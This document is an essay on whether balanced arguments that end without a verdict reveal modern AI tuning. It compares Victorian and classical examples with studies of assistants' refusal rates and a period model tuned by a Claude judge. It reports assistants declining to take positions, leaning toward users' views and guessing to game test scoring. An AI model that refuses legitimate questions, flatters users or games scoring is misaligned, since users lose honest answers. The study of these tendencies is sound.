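Cicero wrote *On the Nature of the Gods* in 45 BC as a conversation between the Epicurean Velleius, the Stoic Balbus and the Academic sceptic Cotta. In the passage printed as *Velleius on Divinity*, Cicero says he will set out various philosophers' opinions to escape "the reproach of partiality". He adds that disagreement among the most learned creates doubt even in people who think they know the answer. *Cicero's Project in On the Nature of the Gods and On Divination* finds the point of the dialogue in its opening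 sentence, where Cicero calls the question of the gods' nature very difficult and inquiry into it necessary for moderating religion.

Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods* ends its three books of argument with a single sentence in which the company parts. Velleius, an Epicurean, thought Cotta's case the truer one, while Balbus's seemed to Cicero, who had been listening, closer to a likeness of the truth. Neither man sided with his own school, since Cicero, like Cotta, belonged to the Academy.

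David Hume borrowed this ending for his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. He wrote most of the work in 1751–2 and last revised it in 1776, shortly before his death. It was published in 1779. Cleanthes argues that the order in nature points to an intelligent designer, Philo raises sceptical objections, and Demea defends orthodox belief. In the last part, Part XII, their young listener Pamphilus ranks Philo above Demea but thinks Cleanthes comes "nearer to the truth" than either.

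There are good reasons not to treat this as Hume's own verdict. Pamphilus gives no argument for it, and he is hardly impartial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes him as a professed student of Cleanthes, and Demea says early on that Cleanthes might almost regard him as an adopted son.

The answer also depends on which question a scorer is asking. Pamphilus begins by calling God's existence obvious and God's nature obscure. In the last part, Philo agrees that reason establishes some deity. He thinks the remaining dispute is about how closely the cause of order in the world resembles a human mind, and that nobody can settle it, just as nobody can settle whether Hannibal was a great man or a very great one. Philo, Cleanthes and Pamphilus therefore share a verdict on God's existence, but the dialogue contains only Pamphilus's preference on God's nature.

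Both preferences should still count as verdicts, like Whately's moderate ones, because neither narrator retracts his. The scorer should attribute each to its narrator and record that it is weak. The same rule must apply to models, so an assistant that calls one side somewhat stronger on balance has also given a verdict, as Pamphilus does when he says "nearer to the truth."

### "Much might be said on both sides"

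Joseph Addison made a joke of the open ending in the *Spectator* for 20 July 1711. Sir Roger de Coverley, a country knight, is riding to the county court when two men ask him to settle an argument. Tom Touchy, who is notorious for suing his neighbours, has said that a certain person could sue the other man for fishing in part of the river. Sir Roger hears them both at a trot and pauses "with the Air of a Man who would not give his Judgment rashly". He then tells them that much might be said on both sides, which satisfies both men because neither has been found wrong.

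Later that day the narrator uses the same phrase. An innkeeper has put Sir Roger's portrait on the inn's sign, and Sir Roger has paid a painter to turn it into a Saracen's head by adding whiskers and a scowl. Sir Roger asks whether it still looks more like him than like a Saracen. The narrator can see a resemblance, but he holds back his laughter and replies that much might be said on both sides.

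Addison evidently expected readers to recognise the phrase as a way of avoiding a judgment. He also calls Sir Roger's remark a "Determination", and part of the joke is that people who ask for a ruling expect to get one. The episode therefore gives some support to the idea that period readers expected verdicts, but it also shows that people could politely avoid giving one. Collections such as *Days with Sir Roger De Coverley* kept the episode in print, so a model's training text could easily contain it several times.

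Of these examples, Sir Roger's answer comes closest to trained hedging. It annoys nobody, but he has not found that the evidence about fishing rights is evenly balanced. Post-training that favours answers which offend neither side could teach a model to answer the same way.

### Handbooks and symposia

Reference books contain many more open endings. Askew wrote *Pros and Cons* (1896) for newspaper readers and debaters, and set out the arguments on more than two hundred questions, from Alsace-Lorraine to the sea serpent. He numbered the arguments in favour and, where he could, gave each objection the same number as the argument it answered. He promised to be as fair and impartial as possible, and added no conclusions.

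Askew's entry on women's suffrage, in the fourth edition of 1899, has 19 arguments for and 15 against. One of the arguments for it is that clergymen and old men vote although they do not fight, which is also the point made in the invented period answer at the start. The last argument against is that Parliament decides wider questions than local bodies do, so women's fitness to elect local bodies proves nothing about their fitness to elect Parliament. Someone who read only that sentence would wrongly record a verdict against women's suffrage. Reading only the last sentence of other entries would lead to the same mistake, because Askew always put the objections last. He knew that some people thought this order left the pros "at the mercy of the cons".

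Other handbooks also presented both sides of a question. Brookings and Ringwalt, in *Briefs for Debate* (1896), offered 75 outlines for students of public speaking, with an introduction warning that readers would still have to think for themselves. Craig, in *Pros and cons, complete debates* (1897), promised questions "fully discussed in the affirmative and the negative". Revised editions of Askew followed in 1906 and 1911, and in 1910 Edith Phelps compiled articles for and against women's suffrage for an American series of debaters' handbooks. These books lack verdicts partly because debating societies would hear the arguments and then vote, as the London societies had done a century earlier.

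A periodical could print a debate in which every writer took a side but the debate as a whole reached no conclusion. In 1877 the *Nineteenth Century*, a new monthly review, ran a "Modern Symposium" on the soul and future life. Frederic Harrison had argued that people live on only through their influence on others, and a series of writers responded. In *A Modern Symposium II*, the biologist T. H. Huxley compared Harrison's essay to a famous one on the snakes of Ireland, whose point is that there are none. He found little new in Harrison's views or his arguments for them. Harrison replied at the end, but no editor or vote decided who was right.

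A contributor can thus reach a verdict that the document as a whole does not. Huxley judges Harrison in his paper, but the symposium leaves the question of a future life open. Coming last gave Harrison no more authority to settle the matter than it gave Askew's objections. Askew seems to have drawn a similar distinction in his bibliography, where he sorted many works into "Pro" and "Con". He listed an 1896 symposium on whether suicide is ever justifiable as "Neutral", although its four contributors were free to take sides.

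The same bibliography includes an article built in this way, on profit-sharing between employers and workers, from an 1897 edition of W. D. P. Bliss's encyclopaedia of social reform. Askew says that N. P. Gilman, who favoured profit-sharing, wrote the article and that the editor added a statement of objections. The article has a verdict against Gilman if the editor meant his objections to be final, but none if he added them for balance. A scorer would have to look for a sentence in which the editor judged between the two cases. Encyclopaedias could influence a model more than their share of its training text suggests, because builders have also taken tuning examples from them.

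A model's answer is more like an entry in Askew than a paper in a symposium, because each sets out both sides in a single voice. Whether symposia encourage a model to leave questions open depends, as with parliamentary debates, on whether its builders kept the contributions together.

### Defences of withholding belief

Some Victorians argued openly for suspending judgment. In *Agnosticism* (1889), Huxley recalls that other people were sure they had solved the problem of existence, while he had "a pretty strong conviction that the problem was insoluble". He had coined the word "agnostic" for this position. Askew quotes his rule that people should follow reason as far as it goes and not call a conclusion certain unless it is demonstrated or demonstrable.

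Huxley thought that some inquiries could be settled. In *Agnosticism and Christianity*, he writes that the number of problems ending in "a verdict of not proven" will vary with the individual agnostic's knowledge and intellectual habits. He borrowed the phrase from the Scottish courts, and a program that searched for the word "verdict" could misclassify it as a firm conclusion. The Edinburgh jury in Madeleine Smith's case at least settled whether the court should convict her, whereas Huxley's "not proven" leaves the question itself undecided.

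A short statement in The Huxley File's *Agnosticism*, about as long as a chatbot's answer, is an example of reasoned suspension of judgment. Huxley expects science to destroy the supernatural claims of existing religions, but he warns that existence and natural law are more astonishing than any recorded miracle. He mocks theologians for treating the world as a conjuror's house and their opponents for treating it as a dirt pie made by two blind children, Law and Force. He ends by saying that we know nothing of what may lie beyond observable phenomena. The test would count this open ending as a sign of modern tuning.

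In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argues that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which makes withholding belief a moral duty when the evidence is lacking. He imagines a shipowner who suppresses his doubts about an old ship and lets it sail full of emigrants. When the ship sinks, Clifford holds the owner guilty because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him, and says he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely. Clifford also holds that people too busy to investigate a question should not form a belief about it. He does let people act on probabilities when they have to, so someone following his rule could still recommend a course of action.

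Clifford's essay and Huxley's case for agnosticism both take a firm position. Clifford ends by repeating his rule, and Huxley is sure that his principle is right, so the test would score such works as verdicts. They matter to the false positive rate because they gave other writers, and possibly models trained on them, a respectable argument for leaving questions open.

Their critics thought this was an evasion. Ingersoll reports that Henry Wace, the Principal of King's College, told a church congress in Manchester in 1888 that pleading ignorance of an unseen world was an irrelevant "escape" from Christian belief. Wace argued that agnostics really differed from Christians in not believing the authority behind Christian teaching. The Bishop of Peterborough spoke of "cowardly agnosticism", and Mallock borrowed the phrase to title his reply to Huxley *Cowardly Agnosticism*. A New York publisher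 then collected the quarrel in *A Controversy* (1889), another volume that took no side as a whole, although its contributors did.

Americans could be just as impatient. In 1887 a Boston editor asked 23 professors and other eminent people whether the verdict of science was for or against a future life. In *The Grand Symposium of the Wise Men of the Nineteenth Century*, Buchanan insisted that "all wise men must have clear and positive views" on this subject.

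These complaints support the idea that readers expected verdicts, at least on religion. They also suggest that Huxley and Clifford defended suspended judgment at such length because anyone who declined to answer could expect to be accused of hiding something. If such accusations were common, we would expect period writers who left a question open to defend that choice explicitly more often than an assistant does, though apparently nobody has counted.

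### Comparing the reasons

One proposed improvement to the test is to look at the reason given for not reaching a verdict. On this view, period writers say the evidence is equal or missing, or that readers must decide for themselves, while assistants point to differing values and personal choice. The invented modern answer gave the second kind of reason when it said the question depended on how one weighs individual rights against social stability. The period examples only partly fit this distinction.

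| Example | Reason for leaving the question open | Fits the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sextus | the opposed arguments are equally credible | yes |
| Abelard | students should search for the truth themselves | yes |
| Huxley and Clifford | the evidence is insufficient | yes |
| Hume's Philo, on God's likeness to a human mind | degrees of likeness have no exact measure | no |
| Askew | readers and debaters need an impartial summary | partly |
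| Addison's Sir Roger | neither man has to be in the wrong | no |

Hume's *Dialogues* show why the reason for leaving a question open matters more than the wording. In the opening letter, Pamphilus says that obscure questions suit conversation, and that "Reasonable men may be allowed to differ, where no one can reasonably be positive". The first clause is almost a modern assistant's stock phrase, but the second bases it on the evidence, which leaves nobody in a position to be sure. A program that searched for "reasonable" and "differ" would flag the sentence, while a reader who asked why people may differ would group Hume with Huxley. But Pamphilus also says that opposing opinions are an agreeable amusement "even without any decision", so enjoyment was another reason to leave a dispute unsettled.

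Appeals to the reader's judgment are less distinctive. Hume introduces a friend's argument in his *Enquiry* by submitting it to the reader's judgment, and Cicero says in *On Divination* that his school leaves its listeners free to judge. An assistant that tells users to make up their own minds does much the same. If there is a difference, it is whether the reader is being asked to find a truth or express a preference, and a short answer may not make that clear.

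Appeals to personal choice also have a long history. In the King James Bible, Paul notes that some Christians treat one day as holier than another while others treat all days alike, and he leaves it to each man to be "fully persuaded in his own mind". In "The Will to Believe" (1896), the psychologist William James argued against Clifford that when evidence cannot settle an unavoidable and important choice, people may let their feelings decide. He thought that leaving the question open was also a decision based on feeling. He ended by quoting the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who wrote that each person must act as he thinks best and take the consequences. Stephen still thought people had to choose, and compared life to standing on a mountain pass in a snowstorm, where staying still means freezing to death.

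Even an imperfect difference in reasons could help. As an invented example, suppose that without modern tuning 20 of 100 balanced answers end open, and 2 of those 20 appeal to differing values or personal choice. With modern tuning, suppose that 80 of 100 end open, and 60 of those 80 make such an appeal. The likelihood ratio for modern tuning is then 4 (80/20) for open endings overall, 30 (60/2) for those that appeal to values or choice, and about 1.1 (20/18) for those that give any other reason. Most of the useful information would be in the reason, and an ending like Huxley's would be only weak evidence of modern tuning.

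The subject of the question probably matters too. Philo observes that people can check their arguments against common sense and experience in trade, morals and politics, but not in theology. When the writers here defended suspended judgment in earnest, they were mostly discussing God, the soul or the origin of the world. Sextus and Askew were exceptions, since Sextus applied his method to every subject and Askew wrote up bimetallism as impartially as theism. If the pattern holds more widely, an open ending on the afterlife would be weak evidence of modern tuning. The same ending on women's suffrage would be stronger evidence, unless the model was imitating a debater's handbook.

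## How often present-day assistants decline to take a side

Askew and Huxley had their own reasons for leaving questions open. A present-day assistant may leave a question open because it was trained to hedge, and the value of the test depends partly on how often that happens.

Several studies count answers that acknowledge opposing views, choose a neutral option or refuse to answer. Each of these is close to ending a balanced argument without a verdict, but not quite the same.

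### What developers reward

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. The training rewards responses more the more closely they match these traits. One trait is that on controversial subjects such as abortion and gun control, the model will "discuss different perspectives without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Another is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree", which is almost the stock phrase in the invented modern answer on women's suffrage. Claude therefore leaves contested questions open partly because Anthropic chose to train it that way.

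Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. It also gives Claude similar instructions at the start of every conversation on its website, and has found that they can substantially change Claude's answers. Researchers who use Claude through its API can omit them, but the effects of training remain. This matters for historical models because talkie's builders used Claude as a judge model.

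On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but still wants its models to approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses that the person would like it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that models should help people make their own decisions, and that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully meet the new standard.

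An objective answer can be a plain yes, as it is to the question of whether human activity is warming the climate. On political questions, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", as Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter thezvi compared the October version with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's published rules therefore discourage pushing a view on people, but they seem to leave more room for a verdict than Anthropic's trait about not taking sides.

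### Acknowledging the other side

Anthropic tested its models and several competitors on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair were similar requests from opposite political positions, such as requests for essays defending each party's healthcare policy. Some pairs were requests for stories or jokes, and others were requests to assess evidence or give an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

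One of its grades recorded whether a response acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first published the Sonnet 4.5 figure as 28% and later corrected it.

The grader looked for qualifications such as "however" and "although", and for a straightforward account of the other side, so these percentages don't measure how often a response ended without a verdict. Wesley's sermon on communion would pass, because he states people's excuses for staying away before he rejects them. So would a model's essay that conceded one point to opponents of gun control and then urged Congress to act. Many of the prompts also asked the model to argue for one side, so it had little opportunity to withhold its own verdict.

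The other two grades are no closer to the test:

- **Refusals** were rare, at 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5, but here a refusal meant declining to help with the request. A model that discussed both sides of abortion at length and then stopped could still count as helping.
- **Even-handedness** measured whether the two responses in a pair were equally good. Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. A model could earn a perfect score by arguing firmly for each side in turn, as a hired debater might.

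### The same models before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives better evidence that post-training makes models more neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with WorldPOLL, a collection of 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries. Osman and colleagues filtered out greetings, very short posts and posts that an AI classifier judged uncontroversial.

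For each post, a model first had to identify the position that the politician was taking. It then chose one of four labels for its own stance: support, oppose, neutral or not sure. It did this five times, with questions about whether it agreed with the position, supported it, and so on. Neutral answers were more common after tuning in all three families:

| Model | Neutral answers, base model | Neutral answers, tuned model |
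|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have been encouraging political neutrality. Their result is consistent with that of the WildChat experiment by Bhatia and colleagues.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. A base model may not process a list of options as a question to answer, so some of its choices may not reflect a stance. Even after tuning, Gemma chose "neutral" only 22% of the time. Multiple-choice answers also don't show how a model would end an essay, because a model that picks "support" might still write one that leaves the matter open.

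Gemma's neutrality also depended on the wording. Agreement among its answers to the five questions fell from 60.8% to 49.5% after tuning. When Osman and colleagues excluded the "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement was almost the same before tuning (67.8%) and after (68.2%). The tuned model apparently switched between taking a side and staying neutral more than between support and opposition.

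### Differences between assistants

Timoneda's audit measures something much closer to an open ending. It covers six assistants and 7,500 scripted conversations, most of which began with a user revealing a political view. In the conversations about abortion, the user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models classified all three replies.

Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant says it has no personal views, deflects the question, or describes the sides without endorsing any of them. Answers that give both sides and stop are therefore refusals here, although Anthropic's measure could count them as help. The shares of refusals were:

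| Assistant | Abortion, user revealed no view | Abortion, all conversations | Climate change, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

When the user had revealed nothing, five of the six assistants almost never took a position on abortion, even under pressure. Gemma first gave long answers covering both sides and, when pressed, replied that the question had no objective answer. GPT-5.5, which Yakura and colleagues used as their modern model, took a position in 93% of its replies. The average refusal rate across the six is 73%, about ten times GPT-5.5's rate.

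Refusals in this sense still do not fully match open endings. Timoneda counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a position if the assistant presents it as its own view. Under the test it would be an open ending, because it does not settle whether abortion should be legal. GPT-5.5's 7% refusal rate may therefore underestimate its open endings. For other assistants, the refusal rate may overestimate them, because a response that only says the model has no opinions contains no balanced argument to score.

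The rates also depended on the user's politics. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its replies to everyone else. DeepSeek and Mistral usually refused to answer when asked directly, but their earlier replies had already leaned towards the user's view, which someone reading only the refusal would miss.

How often an assistant declines to take a side can also change between versions of one product. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, when it took a position in no more than 8% of its replies to the first question. By July, Grok 4.3 was giving a position to 34% of strongly liberal users in reply to that question. A historical model tuned on an assistant's answers could inherit the habits of one version, so builders should record which assistant they used and when.

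In an earlier study, *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found a different pattern. They took 107 disputed questions from Britannica's ProCon website, whose format resembles Askew's handbook, reworded them neutrally, and told the models to choose one of two positions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of the time on each of 19 questions, including those on gun control (83.3%) and abortion (37.8%). The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average.

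Claude's refusal rate on abortion is much higher in Timoneda's audit than in Triedman and Shmatikov's study, but the two measured refusal differently. Timoneda asked an open question and counted two-sided answers as refusals, whereas Triedman and Shmatikov required a choice between two positions. The higher rate therefore does not mean that later versions of Claude became more reluctant. The requirement to choose is probably part of the reason the other models almost never refused.

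When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, Claude's refusals disappeared, even when the arguments were evenly balanced. If this holds for historical models, a tester who pasted in one of Askew's entries and asked for a decision might get a verdict from a model that would otherwise hedge.

### Differences between topics

The assistants that refuse to take a side on abortion do take sides on other questions. On climate change, five of the six assistants Timoneda tested took a position every time, and all six condemned Nazism in almost every reply. GPT, Claude and Grok nearly always gave an opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a choice by developers, who risk being quoted if their product takes a side on abortion but risk little if it takes one on pizza.

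The same assistant can also behave differently on different contested topics. DeepSeek refused most questions about abortion, but on Catalan independence it answered most users and tended to agree with them. Claude refused 96% of the time on Catalan independence and no longer treated conservatives differently.

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) found a similar division among ten older models. They asked the models to agree or disagree with statements on 20 topics, and always offered a neutral option and a way to refuse. The researchers scored a neutral answer or refusal as 0 and the strongest stance as 1. When the models were not asked to reason first, their averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.79. Newer versions within a family were less neutral than older ones. The models were consistently neutral about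 religion, but took strong and consistent stances on women's rights and the environment.

None of these studies asked whether women should have the vote, but their findings on women's rights suggest that a present-day assistant would simply answer yes. If so, the invented modern answer in the women's suffrage example, with its serious points on both sides, would be unusual for an assistant in 2026.

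A historical model might still decline to take a side on women's suffrage. The issue is a live dispute in its training text, and tuning could teach it to stay neutral wherever people disagree. Tuning could instead teach it to be neutral on particular modern controversies and firm about women's rights, in which case modern influence would appear as a confident verdict for suffrage. Questions disputed both before 1913 and today, such as capital punishment, avoid some of this difficulty because developers now have a reason to want neutrality on them.

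### When a model has to choose between two answers

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that avoid taking sides in conversation are just as neutral when they judge between two answers. It used five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They collected questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer. These included moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved problems such as whether there are parallel universes. Each model worked in three roles:

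1. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
2. As a judge, it read an answer defending each side and either chose one or declared a tie. In another version it scored the two separately, and equal scores counted as neutral.
3. As a debater, it argued against a copy of itself for three rounds, and a third copy named the winner or declared a tie.

The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. They were much less neutral when judging two answers side by side, and debates usually made them less neutral too. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a given judge called a tie. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training for balanced answers may create only a "facade of neutrality".

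Even among the models that answered, neutrality depended on the response options. When the researchers gave GPT-4o an open-ended prompt that did not mention neutrality, it often picked a side. This helps explain why rates vary so much between studies. It also means that a rate measured with "debatable" as an option may overstate how often assistants stay neutral in ordinary conversation.

The finding matters for historical models because a judge that scores one side of a question higher could pass that preference on to the model it trains, which would then give verdicts with modern content. But both answers in these comparisons took a side, so the experiment did not test whether a judge scores a committed answer above a balanced one that leaves the question open. The judge's choice between those two would reward or discourage hedging.

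### Training that makes a model decisive

An experiment at Google DeepMind is direct evidence that modern post-training can also remove hedging. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write better moral arguments. They hoped a model that argued well would also judge well.

Researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, which ruled out an easy compromise. A language model then argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, writing eight answers from each position.

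The same model also served as the judge. It compared every pair among the eight answers, which makes 28 pairs, and did so in both orders. If it preferred one answer when that answer came first but the other when the order changed, the researchers recorded a tie. They then estimated a strength *s* for each answer with a formula that allows for ties:

P(answer *i* beats answer *j*) = e^(*s_i*) / (e^(*s_i*) + *ν* e^(*s_j*)), with *ν* greater than 1.

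A larger *ν* makes a tie more likely. If two answers are equally strong and *ν* is 2, each wins one time in three and they tie one time in three. Training made an answer more likely if, after an adjustment for length, it did better than the average of the other seven.

A tie here meant that the judge had no stable preference between two pieces of writing. It did not reward an answer for leaving the dilemma unresolved, and the trained model became more decisive in several ways:

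- **Order effects fell.** On ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3% of cases and the trained model's in 6.6%.
- **Hedged advice became rarer.** On posts from people asking for advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring. A larger judge model that took no part in the training also found a fall, though a smaller one of 10.6 percentage points.
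- **The writing became more commanding.** "Must" and "should" became much more common, sentences grew shorter, and words that introduce reasons or concessions, such as "because" and "though", became rarer.

After training, the model described the ambiguous scenarios as ambiguous slightly more often than before, so it had not simply stopped identifying hard cases. It also became less decisive as a judge of arguments written by people, leaving 47.3% of pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%.

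De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the trained model "pliable" because it readily accepted the user's view of a situation. It adopted the user's framing in 7.5% of advice cases, up from 5.2%, and was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise, which is the one in the question, but they did not test this explanation.

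The change in style suggests that the sound of an argument is an unreliable sign of its period. The reward produced the firm style built on "must" and "thus", which can seem Victorian, and the nineteenth-century novels that supplied the dilemmas contributed little. When the researchers trained the model on invented dilemmas instead, it picked up most of the same style at nearly full strength. A historical model tuned in this way could give verdicts in a convincing period manner that it had learned from a modern judge.

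The experiment used one small model, trained once in each condition, and nobody checked its arguments by hand. Removing hedges may be easy even without training. When the researchers put four chosen examples in the original model's prompt, indirect replies fell to 0.1%. Builders who want their historical model to sound decisive can therefore try prompting as well as training.

### Doubt about facts

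Declining to take a side on abortion is different from admitting that nobody knows whether parallel universes exist. People could agree on every fact about abortion and still disagree about the law, whereas a discovery could settle the question about universes. An assistant can treat the two differently. OpenAI wants its models to be open about what they do not know, and it lists expressing uncertainty as a separate principle from objectivity.

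Post-training could encourage neutrality about values while discouraging doubt about facts. Timoneda cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models often learn to guess because of how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know".

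The evidence on judge models is inconsistent, and less direct than that argument about how tests award marks. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges tended to choose "no" when scientific results were mixed, such as on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. Their judges were also less neutral than answerers on unsolved problems. This suggests that a judge may prefer a definite answer when the evidence is uncertain, but here too the judges had to compare two answers that each defended a side.

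In the Gemma experiment, the judge rewarded "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. But it was grading moral arguments, and words such as "may" and "might" also became more common during training. The result does not establish that the judge would penalize a careful statement of factual doubt.

OpenAI found more encouraging results when it compared people's preferences among answers with the rankings of a judge model that applied the Model Spec. People agreed with the judge about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the principle of expressing uncertainty. The disagreements clustered around subjects such as political content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

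Judges can also disagree about how to score a vague answer. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes responses that said only that an issue is complex and that people have different perspectives. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair containing such a response as even-handed, while Claude marked it down for failing to engage with the request. Claude was penalising a lack of substance, so it might have accepted a fuller account of both sides that still reached no verdict.

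A researcher could test whether a judge penalises factual doubt by giving it pairs of answers with the same facts and arguments, only one of which admits uncertainty. Until someone has done this for the judge used to tune a particular historical model, it is hard to interpret the model's answers that leave factual questions open. Talkie's reply about a second world war was a forecast, and anyone in 1930 had good reason to be unsure. A scorer should record that kind of doubt separately from a refusal to say whether something is right or wrong, because only the refusal closely resembles what Anthropic says it has rewarded.

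## Talkie-1930: period text tuned with a modern judge

Levine and colleagues used versions of Claude, an assistant that often declines to take a side, in two of the three steps that turned talkie into a conversational model. If modern tuning can pass on trained hedging, talkie is a good place to look for it.

The base model has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and came out in April 2026 with a tuned version. Its builders hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that summer. In September, Levine and colleagues were still presenting the 13-billion-parameter model on the project's website.

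### How an open ending could enter

Levine and colleagues began with supervised tuning on period books. They chose etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopaedias, and collections of poems and fables, because works with a regular structure are easier to turn into questions and answers. One of the manuals was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859.

Most of these books contain little argument. A cookbook entry ends once it has given the instructions, and a fable usually ends with a moral. An open ending could still come from an encyclopaedia article that describes a dispute without settling it, or from an etiquette manual that tells readers to avoid religion and politics in company. Counting such an ending as trained hedging would be a false positive. If a modern model helped to write the questions or shorten the answers, it could also have introduced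 modern endings at this step.

The second step was preference tuning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge model. Talkie answered prompts to summarize a document, give information or keep a conversation going. On prompts held out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

That rating doesn't show whether Claude also favoured answers that took no side, so it is only a hypothesis that this step taught Talkie to hedge. It could have done so through the summaries. Someone who asks for a summary of a debate usually doesn't want the summarizer's own verdict, and a judge of instruction-following would be right to give a lower score to a summary that included one. Talkie might then also withhold a verdict when a question asks for one.

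Talkie wrote the competing answers itself during training, a method called online direct preference optimization. Claude's preferences could therefore only make talkie use some of its existing endings more often and others less. In an idealized version of the method,

odds of an open ending after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(*d*/*β*)

Here *d* is how much higher the judge scores an open ending than a verdict, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 balanced answers end open before tuning, which is odds of 1 to 4. If *d*/*β* is 1.4, tuning raises the odds about fourfold, so about half the answers end open. If *d* is zero, the rate stays at 20 in 100, and if the judge scores verdicts higher, it falls. Nobody appears to have measured *d* for the judge used to tune talkie.

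The documented leak is stylistic. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie came out of this step "speaking in listicles", the list format common on websites and in chatbot answers. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from an AI judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic in some ways. They presumably did not want lists, so a model can evidently pick up a judge's preferences along with the skill it is supposed to learn. Lists could also affect endings directly, because a list of considerations can stop after its last item, where an essay would seem unfinished.

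For the third step, the researchers generated long conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, discarded the ones that fell short, and trained talkie on the rest. The selection might have favoured replies that acknowledged both sides. Claude might also have asked what could be said for the opposing view, which would give talkie practice in including that view in its answers.

The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 1930 13b it*, mentions the period reference works and an AI judge, but not the conversations with Opus. A researcher who relied on that page would miss one of the two points where Claude could have influenced talkie's manner.

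Outsiders can't test the three steps separately, because talkie-lm, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has only two versions of talkie, the base model and the fully tuned one. The account also has a "modern twin", a base model with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. If the twin leaves more arguments open than talkie's base model does, some of the difference between period and modern endings comes from the training text rather than from tuning.

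One measurement suggests that tuning did not move talkie towards modern prose in general. Luo and colleagues measured how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, in bits per byte, where a lower figure means better prediction. Tuning raised talkie's figure from 1.138 to 1.320 on earlier text and from 1.605 to 1.870 on later text, about 16% in both cases. One tuned version of TypewriterLM, by contrast, did about as well as its base model. If tuning had moved talkie towards modern writing, we would expect its predictions to worsen less on later text than on earlier text. But this measure covers whole passages, and a change in how answers end could be too small to affect it.

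### The answer about a second world war

Talkie's answer about a second world war shows how much depends on the scoring rule. It opens with a "no" and ends by saying that peace depends on a "multitude of factors", none of them safe to neglect. In between, as The Decoder reports it, talkie makes three points in order:

1. The nations have had enough of war and are turning to peaceful pursuits.
2. There are still "smouldering animosities" and "inflammable materials" in Europe, and trouble could start between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia.
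3. A spark "may be applied at any moment", with a conflagration as the result.

| Scoring rule | What decides the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | the opening "no" | verdict |
| Last sentence | the "multitude of factors" | open ending |
| Whole answer | whether the warnings withdraw the "no" | weak verdict, or open ending |

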